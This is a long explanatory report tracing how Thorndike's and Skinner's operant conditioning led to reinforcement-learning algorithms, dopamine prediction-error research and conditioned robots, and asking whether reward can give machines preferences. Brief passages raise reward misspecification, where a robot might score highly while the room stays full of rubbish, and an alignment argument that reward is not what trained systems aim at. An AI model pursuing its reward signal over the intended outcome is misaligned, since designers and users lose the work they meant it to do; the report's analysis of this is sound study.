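# Operant conditioning, reinforcement learning in robots, and whether reward can give a machine preferences

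## What are operant conditioning, reward and preference?

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an action change how often an animal repeats it. In the standard laboratory case, a hungry rat is in a small box with a metal lever. The rat eventually presses the lever while exploring, and a food pellet drops into a tray. The rat eats the pellet and from then on presses the lever more often. Most people watching would say that the rat wants the food. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains programs and robots by scoring what they do, took its central idea from experiments of this kind. People disagree about whether a history of scores could give a machine preferences of its own, partly because psychologists, engineers and philosophers use "reward", "value" and "preference" to mean different things.

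### From the puzzle box to the lever

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike began studying this kind of learning in the 1890s. He shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat worked a latch, and found that the cats got out faster over repeated trials. Thorndike (1911) stated the general rule in *Animal Intelligence* as the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, while those followed by discomfort become less likely. The delay matters a great deal. Thorndike wrote that a cat would soon learn to turn a button that opened the door after one second, but would almost certainly never learn it if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

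Thorndike defined "satisfaction" by behaviour rather than feeling. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. He did not equate satisfaction with what is good for the animal, and gave overeating and drunkenness as examples of powerful satisfiers in humans. On his account, the animal acquired only a bond between a situation and a response. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains, Thorndike's animals did not come to expect anything. A cat with only such bonds would work the latch without any idea of the food outside, so it would be odd to say that it wants to get out and eat.

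In the 1930s B. F. Skinner replaced the puzzle box with the box and lever described above, now usually called an operant chamber. The animal can repeat the action freely in it, so the experimenter can measure the rate of responding. Skinner's lever took about ten grams of pressure, and an untrained rat pressed it from one to ten or more times an hour. That gave Skinner enough presses to reinforce, while keeping the rate low enough for a change to be visible. He logged the presses with a cumulative recorder, which draws a continuous line that steps up slightly with each press. According to a biographical memoir, *Burrhus Frederic Skinner*, he once called the recorder his greatest contribution to psychology.

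Most of the field's vocabulary comes from such experiments. A reinforcer is an event that makes the action before it more frequent. Food is a primary reinforcer for a hungry rat because it works without any learning. A conditioned reinforcer, such as money for humans, works because it has been paired with another reinforcer. If a light comes on every time a hungry pigeon receives food, the light alone will eventually reinforce whatever the pigeon does to turn it on. The light loses this effect once the food stops coming.

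Conditioned reinforcers make chaining possible, in which an animal learns a long sequence of actions and only the last one earns food. Suppose the lever works only while a lamp is on, and the rat can switch on the lamp by pulling a cord. The lamp reinforces the pull and signals that pressing the lever will now produce food. Shaping helps when an animal may never produce the desired action on its own. To get a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, a trainer gives it food for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for stepping closer, then only for moving its head forward, and finally only for touching the spot with its beak. This usually takes two or three minutes with a hungry bird that knows the food tray, while waiting for a first unaided peck might take days.

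When the food stops for good, the animal performs the action less and less, which psychologists call extinction. An animal whose presses were rewarded only occasionally keeps pressing far longer than one rewarded for every press, and after some schedules of occasional reward a pigeon may peck about 10,000 times before it mostly stops. Extinction differs from forgetting, which results from the passage of time alone. Pigeons that had no chance to respond for six years still pecked a good deal when returned to the apparatus. Both also differ from satiety, in which a well-fed pigeon stops working for food but starts again without retraining when it is next hungry.

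### Skinner's definition and the charge of circularity

Skinner (1953), in *Science and Human Behavior*, defined a reinforcer solely by its effect on behaviour. The only way to find out whether an event reinforces is to make it follow a response and see whether the response becomes more frequent. He saw no need to explain the behaviour by a want. Someone who readily takes up an activity, he wrote, "is not showing an interest, he is showing the effect of reinforcement". He dismissed phrases such as "a sense of achievement" as explanatory fictions.

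Skinner did not deny that inner states exist. He thought that they did no work in an explanation, and he argued the point with a chain of three links: an animal goes without water, it is thirsty, it drinks. If we infer the thirst from the drinking, it explains nothing. If we infer it from the lack of water, we could have predicted the drinking from the lack of water directly. The middle link would earn its place only if someone could observe or alter it on its own, and Skinner held that in the case of animals hardly anyone could. This proviso is important for machines. Engineers can read every number inside a trained robot's controller and change any of them, so the practical reason for leaving the inside alone is much weaker than it was for rats. (Reading the numbers is of course not the same as understanding them.)

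Skinner's definition of a reinforcer can seem circular. If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens behaviour, then "the rat presses more because food is a reinforcer" seems to mean only "the rat presses more because it presses more". The psychologist Leo Postman had already raised this objection to Thorndike's definition of satisfiers, remarking that a critic could reword it as "The animal does what it does because it does it". Skinner partly agreed. He said that sorting events by their effects is not circular, but that it would be circular to then claim that an event strengthens a response because it is reinforcing.

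The usual reply comes from Paul Meehl's *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect* (1950), and it saves more of the law than Skinner thought possible. Meehl imagined a Martian who knows nothing of needs or satisfactions and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze until it turns right nearly every time. Turning right twists the rat's body, brings it nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, and puts it in a knotty wooden box with a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these things over a series of rats and finds that only the seeds make a difference. At this stage he knows only that seeds strengthen right turns in this maze, so Postman's complaint still partly holds. Next he makes the seeds depend on pulling a chain, then pressing a lever, then rolling a marble, and they strengthen those actions too.

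Meehl called such a reinforcer trans-situational, and named the claim that all reinforcers are like this the "Weak Law of Effect". The claim would be false if an event strengthened one action but had no effect on another that the animal was known to be able to learn. So a psychologist who has tested seeds on the lever can cite them as the cause of what happens in the maze without circular reasoning.

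Meehl acknowledged that this reply has limits. A very hungry cat will probably never learn to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room and put it in a box to earn food, because eating the liver gets in the way. The law survives this case only if experimenters can show independently that cats can learn to carry things. If they could declare any awkward action unlearnable after the fact, the law would be circular again. Meehl was also much less sure of what he called the Strong Law of Effect, the claim that animals learn in no other way, and described it as a rash leap. *The Relational Definition of Reinforcement*, a later paper on the same dispute, records other defences of Skinner, including that his definition merely stipulates how to use a word. That may well be right, but a stipulation, unlike Meehl's version, cannot explain why any particular rat learned anything.

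Still, this explanation is limited. Meehl compared it to saying that a door keeps closing because it has a spring on the other side. We learn which event strengthened the behavior, but not what changed inside the rat, and in particular whether it now has anything that deserves to be called a desire for seeds.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for the same situation. Consider a robot that collects rubbish in an office and has to get back to its charger before the battery runs out. Its state is everything about its situation that bears on what to do next, such as its location and remaining charge. An action is something it can do in that state, such as entering another room or turning back. After each action, the learning algorithm receives a reward, a single number that it uses to adjust the robot, say +1 for each can collected and −50 for a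 flat battery. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to states and actions, and a human usually writes it. The policy is the mapping from states to actions that the robot follows, which in a simple case is a table with one entry per state.

Many of these systems also store learned values, which are estimates of the total future reward to expect from a state or an action. A learned value can differ sharply from the immediate reward. The robot gets no reward for standing in the corridor next to the charger, but that state may have a high learned value because the robot goes on to collect many more cans afterward.

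Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models with human judgements, traces the word "reward" back to the study of operant conditioning. He quotes a common comparison in which reward corresponds to primary reinforcers and learned values correspond to conditioned ones. The comparison is useful but inexact. Skinner's reinforcer is by definition something that has strengthened behaviour, whereas a reward in reinforcement learning is a number that a designer has chosen, and it remains a reward even if the algorithm is too poor to improve anything. A hungry rat can also see, smell and eat its food, while a robot need not have any sensor for its reward, since the number may go only to the algorithm that adjusts the robot.

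Lambert also warns about the word "value", which in reinforcement learning means an estimate of future reward and in ethics means a principle or something a person cares about. The robot's corridor has a high learned value in the first sense, but this doesn't show that the robot cares about corridors.

### Three things that go by the name of preference

Meehl wrote of his rat's "preference" for the right-hand turn, meaning that it turned right on most runs. In his account, an established preference breaks down on some days, and on many of those days the rat also leaves the seeds uneaten. The rat may have preferred turning right and lost that preference when it was full. Or it may have preferred, when hungry, having seeds to having none, and turned right because the seeds were there. Meehl's use of the word does not distinguish between these possibilities, and it did not need to for his purposes.

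It helps to distinguish choice patterns, preferences and values when asking what reward can give a machine. A choice pattern is a regularity in what a system picks, such as the rat's run of right turns. A coin-sorting machine has choice patterns too. A preference, as the word is used from here on, is an internal state that ranks options and helps to cause choices. It persists between choices and can combine with new information. For example, a rat that ranks seeds above an empty cup has a reason to turn left when it learns that the seeds are now on the left. Values are what an agent cares about for its own sake. Most people prefer more money to less but don't value it in this sense, since they would lose interest in it if it bought nothing. A miser does care about money for its own sake. Skinner observed that a miser may starve sooner than part with his money, and he took this as a case of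 a conditioned reinforcer that remains effective after the primary reinforcers behind it have dropped away.

Each of these can occur without the next one. Economists have long argued about the gap between the first two. Lambert reports some of the more radical positions, including the view of some behavioural economists that preferences do not exist and that talk of them is convenient shorthand for a mixture of habits, social norms and felt duties. If they are right, the question about machines becomes whether the same shorthand fits a robot as well as it fits us. Other economists point out that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish he did not want to smoke.

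### What it would mean for reward to ground a preference

"Ground" is ambiguous too. In its weakest sense, it means that a history of reward caused the preference, much as practice produces a skill. If it means only that, an exact copy of the trained rat, assembled this morning with no past, would have the same preference.

A stronger, constitutive claim is that the history is part of what it is to have the preference, just as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. On this view, the copied rat would behave just like the original but lack the preference, or at least that particular one. No experiment on present behaviour can settle whether this is right, because both rats would give the same results on every test, so it has to be settled by an argument about what preferences are.

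The third claim is about whether reward can make a preference the agent's own. The smoker's craving has a clear history of reinforcement and does move him, but he may regard it as something that happened to him. Human parents also instil many preferences, and we do not usually say that the grown child's tastes belong to the parents. This is a reason to doubt that every preference instilled by a trainer is like the smoker's craving.

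Experiments can at least help to distinguish a preference from a mere pattern of choices, and to show what the preference is for. The four most useful tests come from different literatures, and the grouping is original to this report.

1. Does the disposition change when the outcome loses its worth? Feed the rat until it is full, or make the pellets disagree with it, and see whether it still presses when no pellets come. (Psychologists call this outcome devaluation.) If it presses as before, a bare bond between lever and press may be all there is. If it presses less, something in the rat seems to link the lever to food and to register what food is now worth.

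2. Does the disposition survive the end of reward? Someone who cares about a thing for its own sake should not need regular payment to go on pursuing it. But persistence comes cheap, as the pigeon with its 10,000 unpaid pecks demonstrates. It comes cheaper still in a robot whose engineers have switched learning off, because such a robot will repeat its policy whether or not anyone rewards it. The test means something only while the system can still learn.

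3. Does it carry over to new situations? Move the seeds to the left arm of the maze, let the rat find out, and give it no further training. A rat that goes on turning right has learned a turn. A rat that goes to the seeds by an unfamiliar route has something more general, and the more varied the routes, the harder it becomes to describe what it has as a list of responses.

4. Does it aim at the outcome and not at the signal? In an operant chamber the pellet often arrives with a click, and in a machine the reward is a number that stands in for whatever the designer hoped to get. As long as the two go together, no amount of watching will show which of them the system is after. The experimenter has to pull them apart, with clicks that bring no food, or with a high score for the rubbish robot in a room still full of rubbish, and see which one the behaviour follows.

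## How did the law of effect become a learning algorithm?

Thorndike's law of effect does not specify how much a satisfying result strengthens a response, when the strengthening stops, or which of several earlier responses gets the credit when the reward comes late. A program needs all three to be specified. Psychologists and computer scientists worked out usable answers between the late 1960s and the early 1990s, starting from experiments in which the animal's actions did not affect whether it was fed.

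### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs, food arrives whatever the animal does. A cue such as a light comes shortly before the food, and after some repetitions the animal salivates at the cue. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Leon Kamin refuted psychologists' early assumption that the cue and the food only had to occur close together and in the right order. He did so with an effect called blocking, which he first demonstrated in rats.

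Suppose a rat has learned that a light always precedes food. The experimenter then starts playing a sound whenever the light comes on, and food follows as before. Although the sound and the light are equally close in time to the food, the rat later behaves as if only the light signals food. If the experimenter changes the amount of food when introducing the sound, the rat does learn about the sound. So learning seems to depend on whether the outcome differs from what the animal expected.

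Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into a formula in 1972. For a single cue it is:

ΔV = α(R − V)

V is the strength of the association between the cue and the outcome, which we can read as a prediction of reward. R is the reward that arrives. The difference between them is the prediction error, and α, the learning rate, is the fraction of the error that the animal corrects on each trial. When several cues are present, the V inside the brackets is the sum of their predictions, and the strength of each cue's association changes in response to the same error.

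Blocking follows from the formula. After training, the light has a V of about 1 and the new sound has a V of 0. Together they predict a reward of 1, so when one pellet arrives, the error is zero and the sound's V stays at 0. With two pellets, the error would be 1, and at a learning rate of 0.5 the sound's V would rise to 0.5 on the first trial. Thorndike had left open when strengthening stops. In the formula, it stops when the reward is no longer a surprise.

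Engineers had developed much the same rule. The chapter *Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (1990) describes the parallel between the Rescorla-Wagner model and the least mean squares (LMS) algorithm, a standard tool for processing signals and classifying patterns. This similarity gave psychologists and computer scientists a common subject, and researchers who knew both fields later fixed the model's main defects.

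The model treats each trial as a single unit, so it can't distinguish a reward that comes two seconds after the light from one that comes ten seconds after. It also counts only actual reward when it computes the error. If a sound precedes a light and the light precedes food, animals come to respond to the sound even when it has never been paired with food, and the model can't explain this. The conditioned reinforcers in Skinner's laboratory raise the same problem.

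### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s. They changed what the learner predicts. Instead of the reward on this trial, it predicts the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(t) = expected value of r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine-tenths as much as an immediate one. V is the learned value from the previous section.

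A learner that had to check such a prediction directly would have to wait until every reward had come in, and remember meanwhile which of its estimates were due for correction. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explain how the method avoids the wait. Everything after the first term in the sum is just γ times the value of the next moment. So a correct estimate must equal the reward now plus the discounted estimate for the next moment, and if the two sides disagree, the learner can correct the earlier estimate at once:

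V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "becomes", s is the current state, and s′ is the state that follows. The expression in square brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the Rescorla-Wagner error plus the term γV(s′). With this term, expected future reward raises the error just as immediate reward does. The method assumes that the current state contains all the information that helps predict what comes next.

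A rat presses a lever, hears a click, and then gets food. The food is a reward of 1, the learning rate is 0.5, the discount is 0.9, and the learned values of being at the lever and of the click both start at zero. On the first trial, the click is still worth nothing when it follows the press, so the value at the lever stays at 0. When the food arrives, the error is 1, and the click's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the error when the click sounds is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value at the lever rises by half of that, to 0.225. The food then raises the click's value from 0.5 to 0.75. After three rewarded trials, the experimenter disconnects the food but leaves the click working.

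| Trial | Food | Value at the lever after the trial | Value of the click after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | yes | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | yes | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | no | 0.619 | 0.438 |
| 5 | no | 0.506 | 0.219 |
| 6 | no | 0.352 | 0.109 |
| 7 | no | 0.225 | 0.055 |

With food on every trial, the click's value would approach 1 and the value at the lever would approach 0.9. Food never arrives at the moment of the press, so the value at the lever comes entirely from the click, whose own value comes from the food. This is how a conditioned reinforcer arises in the algorithm. When a click with a value of 0.875 follows a new action, it produces a positive error, just as food would, and so it can strengthen that action without any food.

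The lower half of the table shows extinction. The click loses half its value on each unrewarded trial. The value at the lever rises once more on the fourth trial, because the click sounds before the food fails to arrive, and then falls. A conditioned reinforcer should therefore keep working briefly after the food stops, which fits what Skinner saw when a light no longer brought his pigeons food.

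However, the rule does badly with Skinner's schedules of occasional reward. If food follows the click on half the trials, the click's value fluctuates around 0.5, and once the food stops, it fades one trial sooner than it would from 1. Real animals take longer to stop responding after occasional reward than after constant reward. This simple version of the algorithm lacks their sensitivity to how unusual a run of failures is.

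### Q-learning

So far the rat has only one thing to do. An animal or robot with several options faces what computer scientists call the temporal credit assignment problem. Schultz and colleagues illustrate it with a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze, hits a dead end many steps later, and has to work out which step was the mistake.

In his doctoral thesis of 1989, Christopher Watkins proposed a solution that stores a value for each action in each state. He called this number Q:

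Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The update is nearly the same as before. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and "max" picks out the best action available in the next state. To act well, the learner picks the action with the highest Q.

Suppose the rubbish robot is in a corridor with a single can at its feet. Picking up the can earns 1 and ends the round. Going through a door earns nothing but leads to a heap that earns 3. If the robot tries each option three times, with the learning rate and discount used for the rat, the Q of picking up the can goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875. The Q of going through the door goes 0, 0.675, 1.35. It stays at 0 on the first try because the robot has not yet learned the heap's value. By the third try, going through the door has the higher Q, though that action earns nothing itself. *Machine Learning, Functions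 and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) describes how credit for a reward generally passes back along the sequence of actions that led to it, so the learner can end up forgoing an immediate reward for a larger one later.

This works only if the robot tries the door. A robot that always took the action with the highest Q would pick up the can once, estimate that action's value at 0.5, and keep picking up cans forever. Engineers therefore make it act at random some of the time, much as Skinner relied on a rat's first unrewarded presses. Because the formula uses "max", a bad random move in the next state doesn't lower the estimate for the action that led there.

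A table of Q values is practical only for small problems. For larger ones, engineers train a neural network to estimate Q from what the learner observes. Butlin's example is DQN, a system that reached human-level play on Atari video games in 2015. It received the pixels of the screen and chose among joystick moves, with the game score as its reward. The change in score was its only feedback, since it was not given the correct move or the true Q of the move it had just made. That change is often zero after moves that later prove essential.

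### The policy gradient

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly and need no learned values. Their basic update, which Ronald Williams introduced under the name REINFORCE, comes closer to the law of effect than anything above:

θ ← θ + αR∇log π(a | s)

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the policy, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The term ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move those numbers to make the action just taken more probable. R is the reward that followed, and α is now called the step size. In words: after an action, make it more probable, in proportion to the reward. If the reward was negative, make it less probable.

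The smallest case has two actions, say pressing a lever and pulling a cord. Each has an adjustable number h, and the probability of pressing is e^h(press) divided by the sum of e^h(press) and e^h(pull). Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The learner presses and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, h(press) rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and h(pull) falls by 0.5. The probability of pressing is now 1.65 / (1.65 + 0.61), or about 0.73. A second rewarded press would raise it to about 0.82.

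If both actions always earned 1, this version would still boost whichever one the learner happened to take first, and the learner could come to favor that action by chance. The remedy is to subtract a baseline from R, usually the average reward so far or a learned value. A reward of 1 when the baseline is 1 then changes nothing. Learning now depends on the difference between the actual and expected reward, which is again a prediction error.

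In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the number h a "preference". The word partly fits, because the two numbers rank the actions and help cause the choice, which is part of what this report means by a preference. But only the difference between the numbers affects the learner's behavior, so adding a thousand to both would change nothing it does. And h is attached to pressing, not to food. If the food went bad, h(press) would stay the same until further presses had brought less reward.

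R appears in the rule that changes θ but not in π(a | s), which takes only the state as input. Reward therefore changes the policy without being one of its inputs. (In an Atari game the score may be visible on the screen, but then it reaches the policy as pixels, like the rest of the picture.) Some alignment researchers argue from this that reward is not what a trained system aims at, though the argument needs further premises about what the system has learned.

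### Dopamine as a prediction error

By the early 1990s the error term was a successful piece of engineering with roots in animal psychology. Then it seemed to turn up in the brains of monkeys. *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021) describes how the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz came across the evidence while studying how neurons that release dopamine contribute to movement. He was interested in these neurons because their loss causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. He recorded them while a monkey took a treat from a small box with a door.

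Schultz, Dayan and Montague reviewed a decade of recordings from single dopamine neurons in the midbrains of alert monkeys. The neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or got a drop of fruit juice in its mouth, but not when it got a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water. In one task, the monkey received juice after touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice. After several days, when the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons showed these responses.

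The table above follows the same pattern. Over the three rewarded trials, the error at the food falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, while an error appears at the click. The missing food on the fourth trial produces an error of −0.875. With enough training, the errors move back to the earliest cue that nothing else predicts, which for the monkey was the light. The neurons also responded to the juice again when it came half a second early or late, although the amount had not changed, so they were not merely registering pleasant events.

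Later experiments went beyond correlation by manipulating dopamine neurons directly. Dudhabhate and Costa highlight one by Steinberg and colleagues, who repeated the blocking procedure in rats and used light to activate genetically modified dopamine neurons. This activation was enough to make the rats learn about a cue that would otherwise have been blocked. Other groups showed that silencing the neurons acts like a negative prediction error.

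But Schultz and colleagues pointed out that the signal is a single quantity, much the same for apple and for juice, so an animal that learned from it alone might approach food when it was thirsty. They concluded that other parts of the brain must keep track of what the reward is.

### Challenges to the dopamine theory

Many dopamine neurons do not fit the pattern at all, particularly those outside the pathway from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum. Within that pathway, researchers reported in 2013 that dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, even though there should be no error to signal. Some neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of equal value. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, concede that the original theory is probably too simple but defend a revised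 one. The rising signal, for instance, fits the standard error term if learned value climbs steeply enough as the goal gets nearer. Dudhabhate and Costa accept such revisions but consider other findings harder to reconcile with the theory, above all that dopamine contributes to learning without any reward.

Another objection is that dopamine regulates how an animal performs at the moment of release, rather than what it learns. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, where they used force sensors to detect subtle movements in mice whose heads were held still. But dopamine could do both, as Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), who support the prediction-error theory, argue in a preprint, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*.

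Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) challenge the algorithm itself most directly, in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone followed by a drop of sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and had 50 pairings a day. Another waited about 600 seconds and had six. The first group needed 94 pairings on average before they licked in anticipation, and the second needed fewer than nine. If the learning rate were fixed, as in the worked example, both groups would have needed about the same number of pairings, and the second would have taken ten times as long. Measured in hours, the two groups learned equally fast, so nine out of ten pairings in the first group had apparently contributed nothing. Dopamine responses to the tone differed in the same proportion, appearing after 36 pairings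 in the first group and 3.6 in the second.

Burke and colleagues ruled out fullness and the number of trials per day as explanations, because mice with the short wait still learned slowly when they had only six pairings a day. Mice that got sugar after only half of the tones needed about half as many rewards, which suggests that the learning rate depends on the time between rewards and not between tones. The response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip for a missing reward emerged only after about 107. On the standard account, the two should develop together, because a missing reward should be disappointing once the tone has gained any value.

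Burke and colleagues explain this with a model called ANCCR, in which the animal learns by looking back from a reward to what preceded it, rather than ahead from each cue. They also tested whether temporal-difference learning could explain the results if α grew with the time between rewards. The altered model came closer to the behaviour, but it still needed more total time when trials were far apart, and it got the final dopamine response wrong.

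Other evidence points the opposite way. Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard stimulated a class of neurons in the striatum that project to dopamine neurons, and saw a burst in the dopamine neurons followed by a delayed inhibition (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). Because of the delay, the circuit in effect subtracts its input a moment ago from its current input, which is roughly the γV(s′) − V(s) of the formula. This happened even in mice that had not yet learned anything. Kauê Costa, who was not involved, told Mesa that the case would be stronger if stimulating the circuit also changed what the mice chose. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, says the results do not rule his model out.

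Very strong evidence shows that many dopamine neurons carry something like a prediction error, and the rival models have to reproduce that signal too. Whether the brain runs the algorithm as Sutton and Barto wrote it is much less certain. Q-learning works in a robot whether or not it describes how rats learn. But the argument that a trained robot must want things because a trained rat does, and both learn in the same way, relies on a disputed claim about how rats learn.

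### What remained of Skinner

The algorithms kept Skinner's central principle that consequences shape behaviour, and nobody has to show the learner the right action. Butlin contrasts this with supervised learning, in which an image classifier receives the correct label for every picture. Skinner's account of behaviour did not rely on wants, and none of the algorithms' formulas includes a term for them either.

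Reinforcement learning researchers dropped Skinner's way of identifying a reinforcer by its effect on behavior. In engineered systems, as Schultz and colleagues note, the design goals determine what counts as reward and punishment. The charge of circularity no longer applies, because the reward function is written before the robot has learned anything. But designers have a practical worry that Skinner did not, which is that they may reward the wrong thing. A pellet is food whatever the experimenter hopes to achieve with it, while a reward of +1 for each can collected may not match what the designer wants the robot to do.

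The larger change is that the learner now stores a learned value. This value meets Skinner's condition for including an inner state in an explanation, because engineers can alter it on its own. Suppose a robot has never been rewarded after a click, and an engineer sets the click's value in its memory to 0.875. If the robot is still learning, it will begin to repeat whatever produces clicks, just as it would after the three rewarded trials. The robot never had those trials, so its history alone cannot explain the behavior, and the explanation must include the stored value.

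The number is a limited inner state, though, because it represents only how much reward the learner expects, not what the reward is. The value of 0.45 at the lever would be the same whether the reward was seeds, water or a cleared corridor. A learner that also had a model of the world, and could work out what each action leads to, could store the kind of reward in that model, but none of the algorithms described here needs one.

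## What happened when robots were trained like laboratory animals?

People conditioned robots long before Q-learning existed. Around 1950, in Bristol, the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small battery-powered machines he called tortoises. They ran on three wheels, steered towards light and turned away from obstacles. Walter added a learning circuit called CORA to a model he named *Machina docilis*. According to IEEE Spectrum, the circuit detected repeated coincidences between signals on separate channels, such as a light and a sound.

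In one demonstration, the tortoise had to get round a stool to reach the hutch where it "fed". About a dozen times, Walter blew a police whistle and kicked the machine. He then took the stool away and blew the whistle again, and the tortoise swerved as if the stool were still there. In another demonstration, the whistle came just before a torch beam, and after about twenty pairings the tortoise responded to the whistle alone.

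Walter then tried to teach the tortoise two lessons at once, using the two notes of a British police whistle. He wanted one note to mean an obstacle and the other food. When both sounded, the tortoise usually went to the dark side of the room and circled there for five minutes. Walter called this a sulk and a neurosis, though two conflicting reflexes would explain the circling just as well. He could end it by leaving the machine alone, turning the circuits off and starting again, or disconnecting the learning circuit.

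All this was classical conditioning, since the whistle and the kick came regardless of what the tortoise was doing. The tortoise attached old responses to a new signal but never learned that one of its actions brought food. By the 1990s engineers were training robots on the consequences of the robots' own actions, and some borrowed their methods directly from the animal laboratory.

### A trainer made of software

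In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used "shaping", Skinner's term for training by successive approximations, to describe how they trained small mobile robots in Milan. The robots learned to follow lights, run home at a noise, gather "food", and look for a light hidden behind an obstacle. The statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the training in *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of Dorigo and Colombetti's later book about the work.

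Each robot ran on a collection of if-then rules, each with a strength. A rule might turn the robot left when the left light sensor was brighter. When two rules called for different actions, the stronger one usually won. A reward strengthened the rules that caused the latest action, and a punishment weakened them. Part of the change passed back to the rules that had triggered those rules, much as learned value passes back along a chain of states in Q-learning. Occasionally, the system bred new rules from the strongest existing ones.

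A separate piece of software, the reinforcement program, evaluated the robot's behaviour at every step and sent it rewards and punishments, so no person had to. Using both worked better than using rewards alone. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, which describes the same approach, explains that robots are trained this way because rating their behaviour with a single number is much easier than specifying the correct movement for every moment. Rewarding every step also avoided the problem of credit assignment, because the action that deserved the credit had only just happened.

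The drawback was that the designer had to know what a good step looks like. This is easy for a robot approaching a light, since any move that brings it nearer will do. It is harder when the robot has two jobs, such as following lights while the room is quiet and heading for shelter as soon as there is a loud noise. Dorigo and Colombetti split such tasks up by training one set of rules to follow lights, another to run from noises, and then a third to select which of the two controlled the wheels. Each of the first two sets dealt with only one kind of signal, so there were far fewer possible rules to search through. The engineers could turn off learning in those two sets before training the third.

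Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, reports that a small robot, the AutonoMouse, learned to approach a light under various conditions of noise and damage. According to the 1994 paper, results from simulation carried over smoothly to real robots, although Shalizi notes that the simulated robots learned better.

Some tasks required the robot to do one thing and then another with no change in its surroundings to prompt the switch, so it needed an internal state that recorded which phase it was in. Dorigo and Colombetti remarked that when such a state is very simple, it hardly matters whether one calls it a memory, a representation or a goal. That seems right for a robot with one bit of memory. It also suggests that engineers who find something inside a later, larger system that helps to produce its behaviour may still have to argue about which of these words applies.

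### What Q-learning left out

A rat may press a lever for a long time before any food comes, unlike a reinforcement program that evaluates every step. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Lisa Saksida set out to copy animal training more faithfully. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Skinnerbots* project page, they did so because classical conditioning had a well-developed theory in the Rescorla-Wagner model and its descendants, while operant conditioning had no comprehensive theory.

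Touretzky and Saksida (1996), in *Skinnerbots*, observed that animals learn much more complicated behaviour through operant conditioning than robots then did through reinforcement learning. They named four things the simple algorithms lacked: conditioned reinforcers, changing conditions for reward, explicit sequences of actions, and a way of refining the set of states.

The last two are easiest to see in the task they chose, delayed matching to sample. Psychologists use it to study working memory in rats and monkeys. The animal sees a sample, say a red light, which then goes off. After a delay, a red light and a green light come on together, and the animal gets a reward for choosing the one that matches the sample. At the moment of choice, the lights look the same whichever sample came before, so a Q-learner whose state contains only what it can see now will be right half the time, however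 long it trains. A designer could solve this by adding the sample to the state by hand, but a monkey has to discover for itself that the sample matters.

Trainers change the conditions for reward so that they can teach the task in stages. They may first reward an animal for any response to a light and later only for the correct one. Q-learning is usually used with a reward function that stays the same throughout. If the function changes, the algorithm has to unlearn its old estimates trial by trial, and it cannot treat the earlier lesson as part of the later one.

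### How a skinnerbot learns

To fill these gaps, Touretzky and Saksida (1997), in *Operant conditioning in Skinnerbots*, used a program that looks for conjunctions of events preceding a reinforcer. It counts how often the reinforcer follows each of these conjunctions, which are called predictors.

Conjunctions of events can predict reward better than single events, as this invented example shows. Suppose the learner has chosen the red light on 20 trials and received a drink on 10 of them. "I chose red" is then a poor predictor, since a drink follows only half the time. When the program adds a second event to the description, it finds that a drink followed on all 10 trials that fit "the sample was red and I chose red" and on none of the 10 that fit "the sample was green and I chose red." The program now has two reliable predictors in place of one unreliable one. This captures the fact that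 the sample matters, and in effect the program has refined its own set of states.

The same counting produces conditioned reinforcers. In the laboratory, the pump that delivers the liquid reward makes a noise, which precedes the drink so reliably that the program comes to treat the noise as a reinforcer too. The noise is also a better-timed signal of success, because it follows the animal's choice sooner than the drink does. The program then starts to look for events that reliably lead to the noise, and these can become reinforcers in turn. The sequence grows backwards from the drink, as it does when a trainer teaches a rat a chain of actions.

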